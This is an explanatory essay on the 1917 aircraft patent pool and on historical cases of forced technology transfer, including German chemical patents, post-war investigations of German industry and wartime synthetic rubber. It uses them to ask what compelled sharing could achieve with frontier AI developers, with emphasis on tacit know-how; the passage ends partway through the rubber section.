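# What the 1917 Aircraft Patent Pool Implies for Forcing AI Companies to Share Know-How

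## What did the 1917 aircraft patent pool force companies to share?

In July 1917, three months after the United States entered the First World War, American aircraft makers set up a corporation, the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, to run a patent pool. Its members let one another use their aircraft patents for low, fixed fees. They joined under pressure from the government, which wanted thousands of aircraft and had obtained a law that let it take the main patents if their owners would not agree to terms. The pool lasted until 1975, when the members agreed to dissolve it to settle an antitrust suit.

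A government might one day want frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to share their technology. It might want to spread what those models can do, or only the techniques that make them safer. Whether the 1917 aircraft pool is a guide to doing this depends on what it transferred between companies. Much of the value in AI lies in private files, unpublished training methods and the skill of staff, so a patent pool might transfer very little of it.

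A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention. The state grants it in return for a published description of how the invention works, so anyone may read a patent even though the owner controls the invention's use. A licence is the owner's permission to use the invention, usually given for a fee called a royalty. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents to one another, and sometimes to outsiders, on common terms.

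Under a compulsory licence, the state allows someone to use a technology without the owner's consent, usually for payment. *Patent Suit Over NASA's Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity* (Crouch, 2026) describes a standing arrangement in American law that works much like this. If a contractor uses somebody else's patent in work for the federal government, with the government's authorisation or consent, the owner cannot stop the contractor and can only claim a reasonable royalty from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims.

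A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the information, as a patent requires, ends that protection. Know-how is a looser term for the practical knowledge that people need to make a technology work. Some of it is recorded in drawings and manuals, which others can copy, and some is tacit, meaning that people use it without having recorded it.

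### How the pool came about

The pool grew out of a dispute over how to keep an aeroplane level. Wilbur and Orville Wright did it by twisting the wings in opposite directions, and their 1906 patent claimed any system that varied the edges of the wings in that way. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder who had turned to aircraft, used hinged flaps (ailerons) instead. The Wrights sued in 1909, and Orville won in 1914, after Wilbur's death. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), Curtiss's lawyer, W. Benton Crisp, then suggested a small change in how the ailerons worked, and the Wright company had to start litigating again. In 1916 Curtiss obtained a patent too, and used it to claim royalties from the whole industry.

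Orville had sold his company by this time, and the new owners traded as Wright-Martin. In December 1916 Wright-Martin told other manufacturers to pay 5 per cent on every aircraft they sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The army and navy were already having trouble getting aircraft. The army ordered 366 in 1916 and received 64. In January 1917 the acting secretary of war and the acting secretary of the navy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body less than two years old, to find a solution.

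The committee first considered compulsory licensing. According to its official history (NASA, 2024), Professor Michael Pupin proposed asking Congress to change the patent law to allow it. At the next meeting, the committee instead resolved to recommend that the government buy the basic patents. Wright-Martin was willing to sell, but talks with the company raised another possibility, a cross-licensing agreement like the one car makers already had.

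Charles Walcott, who chaired the committee's meetings, then wrote to President Wilson, and little more than a month later Congress had passed a rider to the naval appropriations bill that provided $1,000,000 for acquiring basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". Condemnation is a forced sale: the state takes property for public use and pays the owner, as it does with land for a road. After the law passed, the committee met the manufacturers on 22 March. Walcott assured them that legal action against the Wright patent was a last resort and that the committee would much rather have a cross-licence.

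After the United States declared war in April, French and British missions arrived wanting far more aircraft than anyone had planned for. The first draft set a fixed fee on each aircraft, which would now bring the patent owners unexpectedly large sums, so the committee decided to cap the royalties. It added Crisp to its patents subcommittee, with a Wright-Martin lawyer to balance him, and by 12 July it had a version that all sides could accept.

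Formally, the pool was a private contract that manufacturers signed and their own corporation administered. No statute required anyone to join. Three trustees held the votes: Crisp represented Wright-Martin and Curtiss, a second trustee represented the other members, and Joseph Ames, a physicist on the advisory committee, was the neutral party.

The compulsion lay in the alternative. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties and, on Bittlingmayer's account, yielded when Congress passed the condemnation law. The government was also the industry's biggest customer. An online history, *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, reports that Wright-Martin and Curtiss received multi-million-dollar contracts immediately after they agreed to the pool. Nor did the threat lapse once they had signed. In 1918, with complaints about the fees continuing, the secretary of the navy raised condemnation again,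 and the members halved the royalties. (The Manufacturers Aircraft Association's *Aircraft Year Book* (1919) presents this cut as the association's own economy on the government's behalf.)

Congress did enact an outright compulsory licence in the same year, but for patents that enemies owned. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917, as Circuit Judge Woolley later summarised it, authorised the President to license American citizens to use those patents. Unlike those owners, the aircraft makers signed an agreement and had bargained over its terms, but with a buyer who could have taken the patents anyway.

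### What members paid, and for what

A firm paid $1,000 to join and then $200 for each aircraft it built. The table shows how the association divided the $200 and how much each recipient would have received from an order of 1,000 aircraft at the original rates.

| Recipient | Per aircraft | On 1,000 aircraft | When payments ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright-Martin | $135 | $135,000 | At $2 million, or when the Wright patent expired in 1923 |
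| Curtiss | $40, rising to $175 once Wright-Martin's payments ended | $40,000 | At $2 million, or when the Curtiss patent expired in 1933 |
| The association | $25 | $25,000 | No fixed end |
| Total | $200 | $200,000 | |

A newcomer with an order for 1,000 aircraft owed $201,000, including the entry fee. Wright-Martin had been demanding $1,000 an aircraft for a single patent, and some firms had paid it. On the same order, that would have been $1 million. The caps were generous by comparison. At $135 each, Wright-Martin needed about 14,800 aircraft to reach its $2 million cap, and the association counted 13,943 built under the agreement by the end of 1918.

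Accounts differ on those caps. NASA's history describes a combined cap of $2 million for the two companies, whereas Bittlingmayer and an October 1917 newspaper report, *Clearing Away All Obstacles*, describe a cap of $2 million for each. The payments support the second version, since each company had received its $2 million by 1933.

In exchange, a member could use every other member's aircraft patents, present and future, with no further royalty unless arbitrators decided a later invention was important enough to earn one. Bittlingmayer counts 130 patents in the pool in 1917. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a conference paper on the association's early politics, says the number soon approached 200. A member could withdraw, but the patents it had put in stayed in the pool. Any reputable builder with government aircraft work could join, which mattered because officials were counting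 on car factories to supply much of the extra output.

### What the terms left out

The agreement covered the aircraft's structure but not its engines or instruments. Leaving out engines was a serious omission if the aim was to spread what American industry most lacked. Walcott had opened an earlier meeting with manufacturers by telling them, "There is not a good American motor made." A separate committee worked on that problem, and makers and officials were to use it to settle an engine's specifications and production procedures. NASA's history traces the wartime Liberty engine to the cooperation that began there, which involved engineers working on a shared design rather than companies licensing patents.

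Even for aircraft structures, the pool's central term gave members no new information. The Wright patent had been public since 1906, and a member's $200 bought the right to use it without being sued.

The agreement probably did not require members to train a rival's workers or reveal shop methods. Bittlingmayer's detailed summary of its terms covers fees, licences, arbitration and withdrawal but mentions no such duty, and neither does the association's own account of 1919. A summary can miss a clause, but the association was writing to advertise how helpful its members had been and would have had every reason to mention such a duty. The 1936 congressional hearings *Pooling of Patents*, which Bittlingmayer cites, reprint the agreement, its supplements and the 1928 version that replaced it.

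The Manufacturers Aircraft Association's account describes voluntary help. New manufacturers were offered designs and sample aircraft, and existing members were asked to give "such assistance as they could" in preparing car factories for aircraft work. Nothing in the account suggests a penalty for firms that gave little.

Drawings were the exception. If a company wanted to build a model whose design belonged to another company, the design's owner "would furnish full plans and specifications" once the builder agreed to pay a set fee. The fee applied when the government ordered aircraft from one manufacturer that used another's design, and it was 1 percent of the purchase price, up to a total of $50,000 per model. The builder paid the association, which passed the fee on to the designer.

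Suppose the government had ordered 1,000 aircraft of a Curtiss design from a car maker at an illustrative $10,000 apiece. One percent of that $10 million order is $100,000, but the ceiling would have limited the fee to $50,000, or $50 an aircraft. With the earlier $201,000, the car maker would have paid a total of $251,000, about 2.5 percent of the order's value, for the right to use the pool's patents and a full set of plans.

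This clause covered much more than patents. A patent describes an invention in enough detail to define a legal claim, while plans and specifications cover a whole aircraft, and a company would not ordinarily give them to a competitor. In terms relevant to AI, companies that paid the design fee got codified knowledge, meaning knowledge recorded in a form that others can copy. The clause is the closest thing in the 1917 agreement to an order that one company hand over its files, and the fee was low. The members later dropped the clause.

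The pool's fees also suggest that its drafters did not mean it to transfer working skill. Members paid by the aircraft and by the model, and the published terms set no fee for the time of an experienced foreman or engineer sent to another firm's factory. Aircraft firms may well have lent people to car makers during the war, but the pool did not oblige them to.

### Were patents really the obstacle?

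Historians dispute whether the pool was necessary. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that patents had not kept anyone from building aircraft, and that officials invented the problem to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation of the patents, then used that threat to force royalties down. Barnett (2015), in *The Anti-Commons Revisited*, likewise finds little evidence that patents reduced or delayed output in several industries, including aircraft. Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) disagrees, citing a December 1916 *New York Times* report on the $10,000 licence. The report shows that the fee was demanded, but not that it stopped production.

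The lesson about know-how depends on what the agreement required members to hand over, which was the same whether or not patents had been holding the industry back. Katznelson and Howells call the pool "a nearly costless technology transfer" imposed on the government's suppliers. That description is fair if technology means patented inventions and designs.

If they are right about the blockage, the point about know-how gets stronger, because permission to use the patents would have been worth less and the shortage of aircraft must have had other causes. The Manufacturers Aircraft Association mentions one in passing. When officials turned to the car industry in 1917, they found that car makers were nervous about the unsettled patent suits and did not know how to design, produce or inspect aircraft. The pool dealt with the suits. To make up for the missing knowledge, a car maker could buy the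 plans of a particular model and hope that the aircraft firms would help.

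## Why is a licence often not enough to use a technology?

In 1917, car makers could license aircraft patents without knowing how to build an aircraft. In many technologies, a company can likewise have permission to use an invention without being able to use it. The usual explanation is that inventors never write down part of what they know.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, named this idea. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi argued that science also rests on such abilities. If so, someone could read everything a laboratory had published and still be unable to do what its staff do.

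Sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh later defined tacit knowledge more practically, as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in *Learning to build the bomb*, Physics Today).

For a government that wants to force disclosure, knowledge that nobody can put into words is a different problem from knowledge that nobody has written down. Riding a bicycle is the standard example of the first kind. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that most people who can ride cannot explain how, and that nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

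In a Physics Today *Q&A*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins gave a good example of know-how that is merely unwritten. The circuit diagram for a certain laser shows a wire from a large capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, though one more sentence on the diagram would also have solved the problem.

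People also withhold know-how on purpose. A company may have a complete written procedure but keep it secret, and for an outsider the effect is much the same as if the procedure had never existed.

An order to disclose works best on knowledge that a company has recorded and is withholding, because officials can name the file, demand it and punish a refusal. If the knowledge is unwritten, the order has to make busy people write it down, and somebody has to know what to ask them for. If the knowledge cannot be put into words, an order for documents will produce nothing useful, and the state would have to order people to work alongside the recipients. A court can check whether a firm delivered a drawing, but would struggle to check whether an engineer had taught well. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) builds this difficulty into an economic model,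 in which contracts to pass on tacit knowledge are incomplete because outsiders cannot verify the knowledge itself.

### Copying a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) provides the best-known evidence on how these barriers work in practice. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which gives it more power. At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this problem by firing very short electrical pulses across the line of the beam. It announced the laser in early 1970, after two years of official secrecy.

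A TEA laser was not hard to build for those who knew how. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed their staff at length, and later did the same at the North American laboratories the technique had come from.

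Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published by then. Laboratories learned to build one by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins mapped twelve transfers of information between laboratories, four of which involved someone moving for a long period. Many laboratories still failed after a visit and had to call or visit again.

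A go-between could pass on how to build a laser only if they had built one themselves. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made a laser, and both failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work. They could not explain why, and they gave up.

Some of this was secrecy. A member of Origin said that published articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Nobody refused visitors outright, but scientists who felt they were competing answered questions without volunteering anything, so visitors learned only what they already knew to ask about. The exception was a large government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon, which was so far ahead of the British universities that it had little to lose by helping them.

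But openness had limits too, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. A scientist visiting from Origin realised, only because of previous experience, that another laboratory's laser was working thanks to a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant. This problem differs from the three already described. The laser's owners did not know that the property mattered, although nobody was hiding it and it would have been easy to write down.

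A misunderstanding about the electrodes wasted time and money. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very closely, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had complete success with a rough shape made using templates and a file, as did an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that communication between the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations were accurate, but they made things worse because they came without any guidance on which details mattered.

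Origin and another North American laboratory sold two Canadian firms patent rights for versions of the laser, and also gave them engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. So even in a commercial deal that both sides wanted to succeed, the patent rights were only part of what was transferred. Helping others also took time away from the helpers' own work. One of the inventors told Collins that invitations to lectures and conferences had stopped the development programme for a full year.

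Collins admits that the laser is an unusually good case for the argument. The field was new, so scientists had not learned the necessary skills as students, and a laser either works or doesn't. An older technology that thousands of engineers study at university would probably be easier to pass on in writing. But a similar problem arose when physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing after a blow. Western groups could not match the result for about twenty years. The Moscow group hung its crystals from silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after its members had visited Moscow and one of the Russians had come to Glasgow. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, also stresses trust. Years of failure had given people reason to doubt the Russian measurements, and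 personal contact helped to overcome that doubt as well as to pass on the technique.

### Copying a bomb

Nuclear weapons are a harder test than a £2,000 laser, because states have had every incentive to write down what their designers know and to steal what other states have written. They are also much closer to the kind of technology that governments fight over. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chapter on the subject in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories, and on the history of how the bomb spread.

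The wartime physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some purified plutonium, a job the planners had expected to do elsewhere, but many worked on engineering problems that had seemed trivial at first. For instance, the team had assumed it could get a suitable gun from the army or navy to fire one piece of uranium into another, but it ended up designing most of the gun itself.

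Decades later, designers still said their work depended on judgement. They had large computer programs that simulated explosions, but they needed experience to know which parts of the output to trust. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed, explaining, "It's too dynamic." New designers learned from senior ones, and interviewees said it took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

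The factories also relied on unwritten skill. In one bonding process, workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface. A slight change in the surface's shine showed when they had finished, and the human eye was better than any instrument at spotting it. The specifications were never complete, and production staff learned to fill the gaps.

The historical evidence on copying is less clear-cut. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and measurements. The Soviet team decided to copy it. Even with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, they took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

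Four years is a poor measure of how much of the knowledge was tacit, though, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and would have had to do so even with perfect instructions. The design work is better evidence. Even with the stolen documents, chemical engineers had to work out for themselves how to cast large blocks of uniform explosive, and the team had to bring in experienced engineers to make the parts and the electrical system.

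Like the Soviet Union, Britain set out to copy the plutonium bomb, but it also had personal contact with the original project, because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The work still took from 1947 to 1952. Experience at Los Alamos was evidently no substitute for factories and skilled workers. However, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that every overseas programme's first test seems to have succeeded, mostly with little help from anyone who had built a bomb before. Capable teams managed to recreate the missing knowledge, though its absence made the work slower and larger.

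The chapter's boldest claim is that the skill could disappear if designers retired without training successors for long enough, say two generations. The documents would survive, but a later team would have to do something closer to inventing the bomb again than to following a recipe. MacKenzie and Spinardi support this with one suggestive episode. During a three-year pause in American testing from 1958, some experienced staff left and the remaining designers came to trust their computer models more. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the models had badly underestimated how much ageing affected the weapons.

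The claim is a forecast, since the episode shows only that judgement went unchecked for a few years, not that a skill died out. Many of the interviewees also had a stake in the answer. They opposed a test ban that threatened their work, and saying that only practice keeps designers competent was an argument against the ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognise this and add three limits to the claim: knowing that a bomb is possible makes a second attempt easier, civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work teach some of the same skills, and a group content with a crude weapon might need much less expertise.

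### What does it cost to move knowledge?

Lasers and bombs show that transfer can be hard, and the economist David Teece tried to estimate how much it costs in ordinary manufacturing. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measured the value of the resources that companies used to get a production technology working in a plant in another country. Across 26 projects, this averaged 19 per cent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. For a plant that cost $10 million in all, that would mean about $1.9 million on average, but it could be as little as $200,000 or as much as $5.9 million. A licence fee would be extra, because it pays the owner for permission and uses up no engineering time.

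Experience reduced the cost of a transfer the most. Companies that had already set up the same process elsewhere transferred it more cheaply, and so did companies whose technology was older or more widely used. A second study, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977), used data on twenty projects to estimate how much more companies paid to finish sooner. Rushing was more expensive when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A government that forces a transfer in an emergency would probably want new technology quickly, and that combination is expensive. Its supplier would also be reluctant, whereas the companies in these studies were trying to make their projects work.

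Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, uses a broader term for the same problem, "sticky information". *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use, whatever the cause of that cost. Information is equally sticky if it costs $100,000 to write up clearly, if the recipient needs $100,000 of training to understand it, or if the owner charges $100,000 for a licence. Tacit information is one kind of sticky information, according to von Hippel's *Collected Papers* page.

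A compulsory licence can abolish or cap the owner's charge, but it leaves the other two costs unchanged. If the charge was most of the stickiness, the licence solves the problem, but if it was a small part, outsiders will get permission for something they still can't do. Von Hippel also found that when the sticky information needed to solve a problem is all in one place, people tend to solve the problem there. It may therefore be cheaper to bring the work to the experts than to transfer their expertise elsewhere.

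The cost of learning to use a technology depends on who is learning it. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, defines its title phrase as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. The paper argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters, and that firms build it partly by doing their own research. A firm that has never worked in a field may not be able to tell good advice from bad, so a file that is worth a great deal to a close rival can be worth almost nothing to a newcomer.

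In the laser study, too, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had, though luck also played a large role. *Empirical Investigation of the Roles of Prior Knowledge and Learning Activities* (2004) looked at 120 transfers of technology from universities to companies and found that companies benefited more from projects in which they did more learning of their own. This is a correlation, and companies may have put more effort into the projects that looked most promising. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a recipient can just wait for the technology to be delivered.

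### Is "tacit" often just another word for "expensive to write down"?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that their colleagues overused the word "tacit", applying it to almost any knowledge that is hard to transfer, including a great deal that could be written down. Members of a trade may rely on shared manuals and conventions that they learned long ago and no longer consult, so an outsider may not see where their knowledge comes from. Whether anyone records such knowledge depends mainly on the cost of doing so and who would benefit. If they are right, a government that wanted know-how could get much of it by paying for documentation.

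The laser case supports them better than its reputation suggests. Much of what the British laboratories lacked was either secret or could have been written down in a sentence. Collins notes that a later journal article gave scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers, so fuller documentation was possible once somebody had a reason to produce it. An American laboratory then set out to build a laser from that article, but its staff first telephoned the writers to check that the tolerances were correct, and after the call they changed the electrode material.

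Their argument works less well for the transformer, because no payment could have persuaded its owners to record a fact whose importance they had not noticed. Money might have paid for experiments that revealed it, but a government could not expect to get new research by ordering disclosure. This problem should be most common in young technologies, where people can often make something work before they can explain why it works.

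The weapons laboratories are the hardest case for the three economists to explain, because the laboratories had the money to write things down and could classify the results, so they had no need to fear that a rival would read them. A designer still tried to write the textbook and failed. A defender of the economists' view could reply that the failure was itself about cost, since one of the weapons specialists called full specification "an infinite task", which suggests that the knowledge was too expensive to write down rather than impossible to put into words. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a government with a deadline can't wait for documentation that would take an infinite amount of time, whatever the missing knowledge is called.

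On balance, Cowan, David and Foray seem right that labelling knowledge "tacit" should not end the inquiry. Some of this knowledge could be obtained by ordering or paying its holders to share it, and some could not, but we can't tell from the label alone how much is of each kind.

### Four questions to ask about any technology

Asking about the particular technology is more useful. The evidence suggests four questions that a would-be licensor needs to answer before deciding what to compel.

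1. **What is recorded?** This covers drawings, data, code, procedures and notes of failed attempts, whether or not the owner has published them. An order to disclose can reach these directly. It helps to ask separately what staff could record if someone paid for their time.
2. **Who can read it?** A document is useful only to people with the right background and equipment. The Soviet physicists could make sense of Fuchs's description, and most governments in 1945 could not have done so. If the only capable readers are direct competitors, they are also the people the owner will most want to keep out.
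3. **What must someone show in person?** One test is to give a competent outside team the documents and see where it gets stuck. Another is to look at voluntary deals. If willing sellers routinely include training and consultancy, as the Canadian laser laboratories did, a bare licence is probably not worth much.
4. **How fast does it go out of date?** Origin first ran its laser in early 1968 and had a more sophisticated version by that autumn, but the first journal article did not appear until June 1970. In a field that moves like this, a single handover ages quickly, and recipients need continuing access. In a slow field, the greater danger is that the people who know how to do the work retire.

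## What happened when governments took technology that depended on know-how?

In October 1917, three months after the aircraft makers formed their pool, Congress opened enemy-owned patents to Americans. An aircraft firm could at least lend a new manufacturer an engineer, but the German chemical companies were on the other side of the war, so American firms had to work from little more than the patents.

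Governments have since tried other ways to obtain know-how. During the Second World War the United States had oil and rubber companies exchange technical information, and after 1945 the Allies sent thousands of investigators into German factories. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) backed a South African laboratory that set out to copy a Covid-19 vaccine without its maker's help.

### German chemical patents after 1917

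German firms held 70 per cent of American patents from 1900 to 1910 on synthetic organic compounds, which include many dyes and drugs. In 1918 Congress went further than the 1917 law and allowed an official, the Alien Property Custodian, to take and sell enemy patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed the chemical patents to American firms at below-market rates. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, count more than 4,500 such patents, of which American firms licensed 727, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

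Having a licence did not mean a firm could make the product. In late 1919, American dye companies were making only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. When the chemical company Du Pont began making indigo, the first batches came out green. During a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a German patent and failed.

Some of the gaps in patents were deliberate. The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, which goes into fertiliser and explosives, by combining hydrogen with nitrogen from the air. The reaction needs a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up. The German company BASF described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in great detail in its patents, but avoided specifics about its catalysts and how it prepared them. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

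Having the machinery didn't solve the problem either. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the patents and production equipment of Bayer, another German firm, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

American companies acquired the know-how they lacked through long practice and by finding people who already had it. Du Pont had a head start with indigo because a British firm, Levinstein, had agreed in 1916 to share its secrets, including some that came with a German plant Britain had confiscated. Du Pont still needed years of experiments, and in the early 1920s it recruited German dye chemists. Winthrop's owner, which had bought Bayer's seized assets, agreed in 1923 to give Bayer half of Winthrop's profits in return for technical help.

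Moser and Voena measured how the licences affected American invention in the longer run. They used 7,248 of the patent office's narrow categories, 336 of which contained at least one German patent that an American firm had licensed. They compared the postwar rise in patenting by American inventors in those 336 categories with the rise in the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that helped all of organic chemistry equally, such as tariffs or better scientific training.

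The categories with licences each gained, on average, an extra 0.151 American patents a year, or about one every six or seven years. That is an increase of nearly 25 per cent over the average of 0.619 a year. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of 8 to 40 per cent, and the lowest of these is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Moser and Voena summarise the increase as "about 20 percent".

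The increase first shows up clearly in patents from 1927 and is strongest after 1931. Since the patent office took two or three years to grant a patent, the main increase in applications came six to nine years after most of the licences. Moser and Voena think American firms had to learn to make the German products before they could improve on them. Du Pont's record fits this explanation. Its patenting rose about four times as much in categories where it held a licence as in those where other firms did, although it chose its licences and may have picked fields it was already working on.

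To check whether firms had taken licences in fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, and found no similar rise. They also found signs that American firms took licences in the fields where they were weakest, which would make the estimate too low.

A harder objection is that the war had removed German competitors. German inventors received 103 American patents in the licensed categories in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 again in 1930. Moser and Voena take this quick recovery as evidence against the objection. But across all of organic chemistry, Germans received over a third more patents in 1930 than in 1911, so they recovered less fully where Americans had licences. Weaker German competition may have caused some of the American gain, or the American gain may have limited the German recovery.

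Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, found that the licensing was associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany. This runs counter to the usual argument against seizing patents, that owners will stop inventing. The Hoover Institution's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Innovation*, which summarises an earlier version with a higher estimate of 38 per cent, reports that firms whose patents Americans had licensed began to patent more in the same fields, and that more firms became active in research in those fields. The suggested explanation is that licensing increased competition.

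This is reassuring about patents, but it may not apply to know-how. The German firms lost their exclusive rights in one foreign market but kept their laboratories, their chemists and everything they had left out of the patents. By 1921 they were competing in the United States again. Because they still had so much of their lead, it made sense to invent more. If the Americans had been able to take the know-how as well, the German firms might have had less reason to keep investing, but the study cannot show whether they would have.

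### German industry after 1945

By 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and could demand far more than patents. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) describes how Britain and the United States recruited investigators from industry, gave them military uniforms and nominal ranks, and sent them into factories to question staff, copy papers and mark machines for removal. Scientists who refused to cooperate risked jail. By one British count, Britain sent about 10,000 investigators and the United States about 600. They studied technologies ranging from synthetic fuel and jet aircraft to butter-making machinery.

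British officials wanted written reports because any firm could read them and allies could have copies. They put competing companies on the same team, expecting each to stop the others from leaving out the best material. The reports went to libraries in industrial cities, and the Soviet embassy bought every one, at an estimated cost of more than $400,000 a year.

Within months, British industry complained that the reports were not enough. By October 1946 the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, agreed that the information was "quite insufficient" for a newcomer to set up and run a process. Courtaulds, a textile and chemical company, had already sent a team to a plant at Dormagen owned by the German chemical combine IG Farben. Courtaulds said that only the technicians there could provide what it needed to build its own plant. The chemical manufacturers' association told officials that much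 of the know-how was "impossible to put into words".

From July 1946, officials moved towards letting individual firms send their engineers to Germany for longer visits, with less report-writing. A panel under Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson, had meanwhile been arranging for German specialists to work in Britain. Darwin thought it far better to employ the Germans than to interrogate them.

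The change made the benefits much harder to share. A library could lend the same report to a hundred firms, but an engineer who had spent a month in a German plant took that experience back to one employer. O'Reagan repeats a story from veterans of the army unit that handled transport. A Mr Muschamp, visiting as an investigator, ordered the unit to ship machine tools to his company. The officer in charge objected that the unit could send goods only to government agencies. Two days later, the unit received instructions from London to address the tools to the Ministry of Supply, care of Muschamp's company.

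France and the Soviet Union relied less on documents. According to Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, the French sent students to train in German institutes and invited German experts to visit French industries. The Soviets also worked with some Germans in Germany, but they moved whole establishments to the Soviet Union too, including equipment and staff, whether or not the staff wanted to go. French officials doubted that removing people would work because they thought a scientist cut off from familiar surroundings became "practically sterile".

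Most of the British effort wound down in 1947 and 1948. O'Reagan gives no figures for how long firms took to get German processes running. The main American agency claimed in 1947 that the country would gain perhaps a thousand times what the project had cost. O'Reagan distrusts such estimates, partly because the agencies collected them to justify their own existence.

The documents may also have disappointed people because the technology was often no better than what the readers already had. Many American investigators said so when they came home, and an American machine-tool journal complained that fewer than one report in ten contained anything useful to industry. German firms did lead in parts of chemistry and aeronautics, but in many other fields the reports would not have been valuable even with the know-how.

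British complaints were more often about the method than about the technology, so they are better evidence that know-how was missing. They still need some caution, because firms had a commercial reason to say that only a visit would do. A firm's rivals could read a report but could not share in its private visit. Some people also found the documents worth using. In the 1970s, after the oil embargo revived interest in synthetic fuel, researchers at Texas A&M University went back to the captured German files, and chemical companies helped pay for the translation.

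### American synthetic rubber

When Japan's advance across Asia cut off most of the United States' natural rubber, the US government tried to get willing companies to share know-how. A government corporation, the Rubber Reserve Company, paid for factories that private companies designed and ran. The factories mainly made Buna S, a synthetic rubber invented in Germany that is made from the chemicals butadiene and styrene and could replace natural rubber in most tyres.

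Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights to Buna S through agreements with IG Farben. Time reported that all American owners of synthetic rubber patents pooled them in the Rubber Reserve Company on 19 December, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor. Time credited this largely to "nudges" from the Department of Justice. Standard and the four biggest tyre companies also agreed to share trade secrets. The Polymer Science Learning Center calls this the first time so many American companies had done so.

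A study for the Senate by the economist Robert Solo, Solo (1959), in *Synthetic Rubber*, sets out the terms, which differed from one stage of production to another:

- **Making the rubber.** Companies got free use of the Buna S patents if they offered their own on the same terms. They also had to provide technical information under a common system for collecting and exchanging it.
- **Compounding it.** The four tyre companies shared patents and information about how to mix rubber with other ingredients, without royalties. Much of this had been secret formulas.
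- **Making butadiene and styrene.** The government paid producers a flat royalty of an eighth of a cent per pound. They then divided the money according to whose patents each had used. Under the main agreements, a technical adviser decided what information one company should pass to another.

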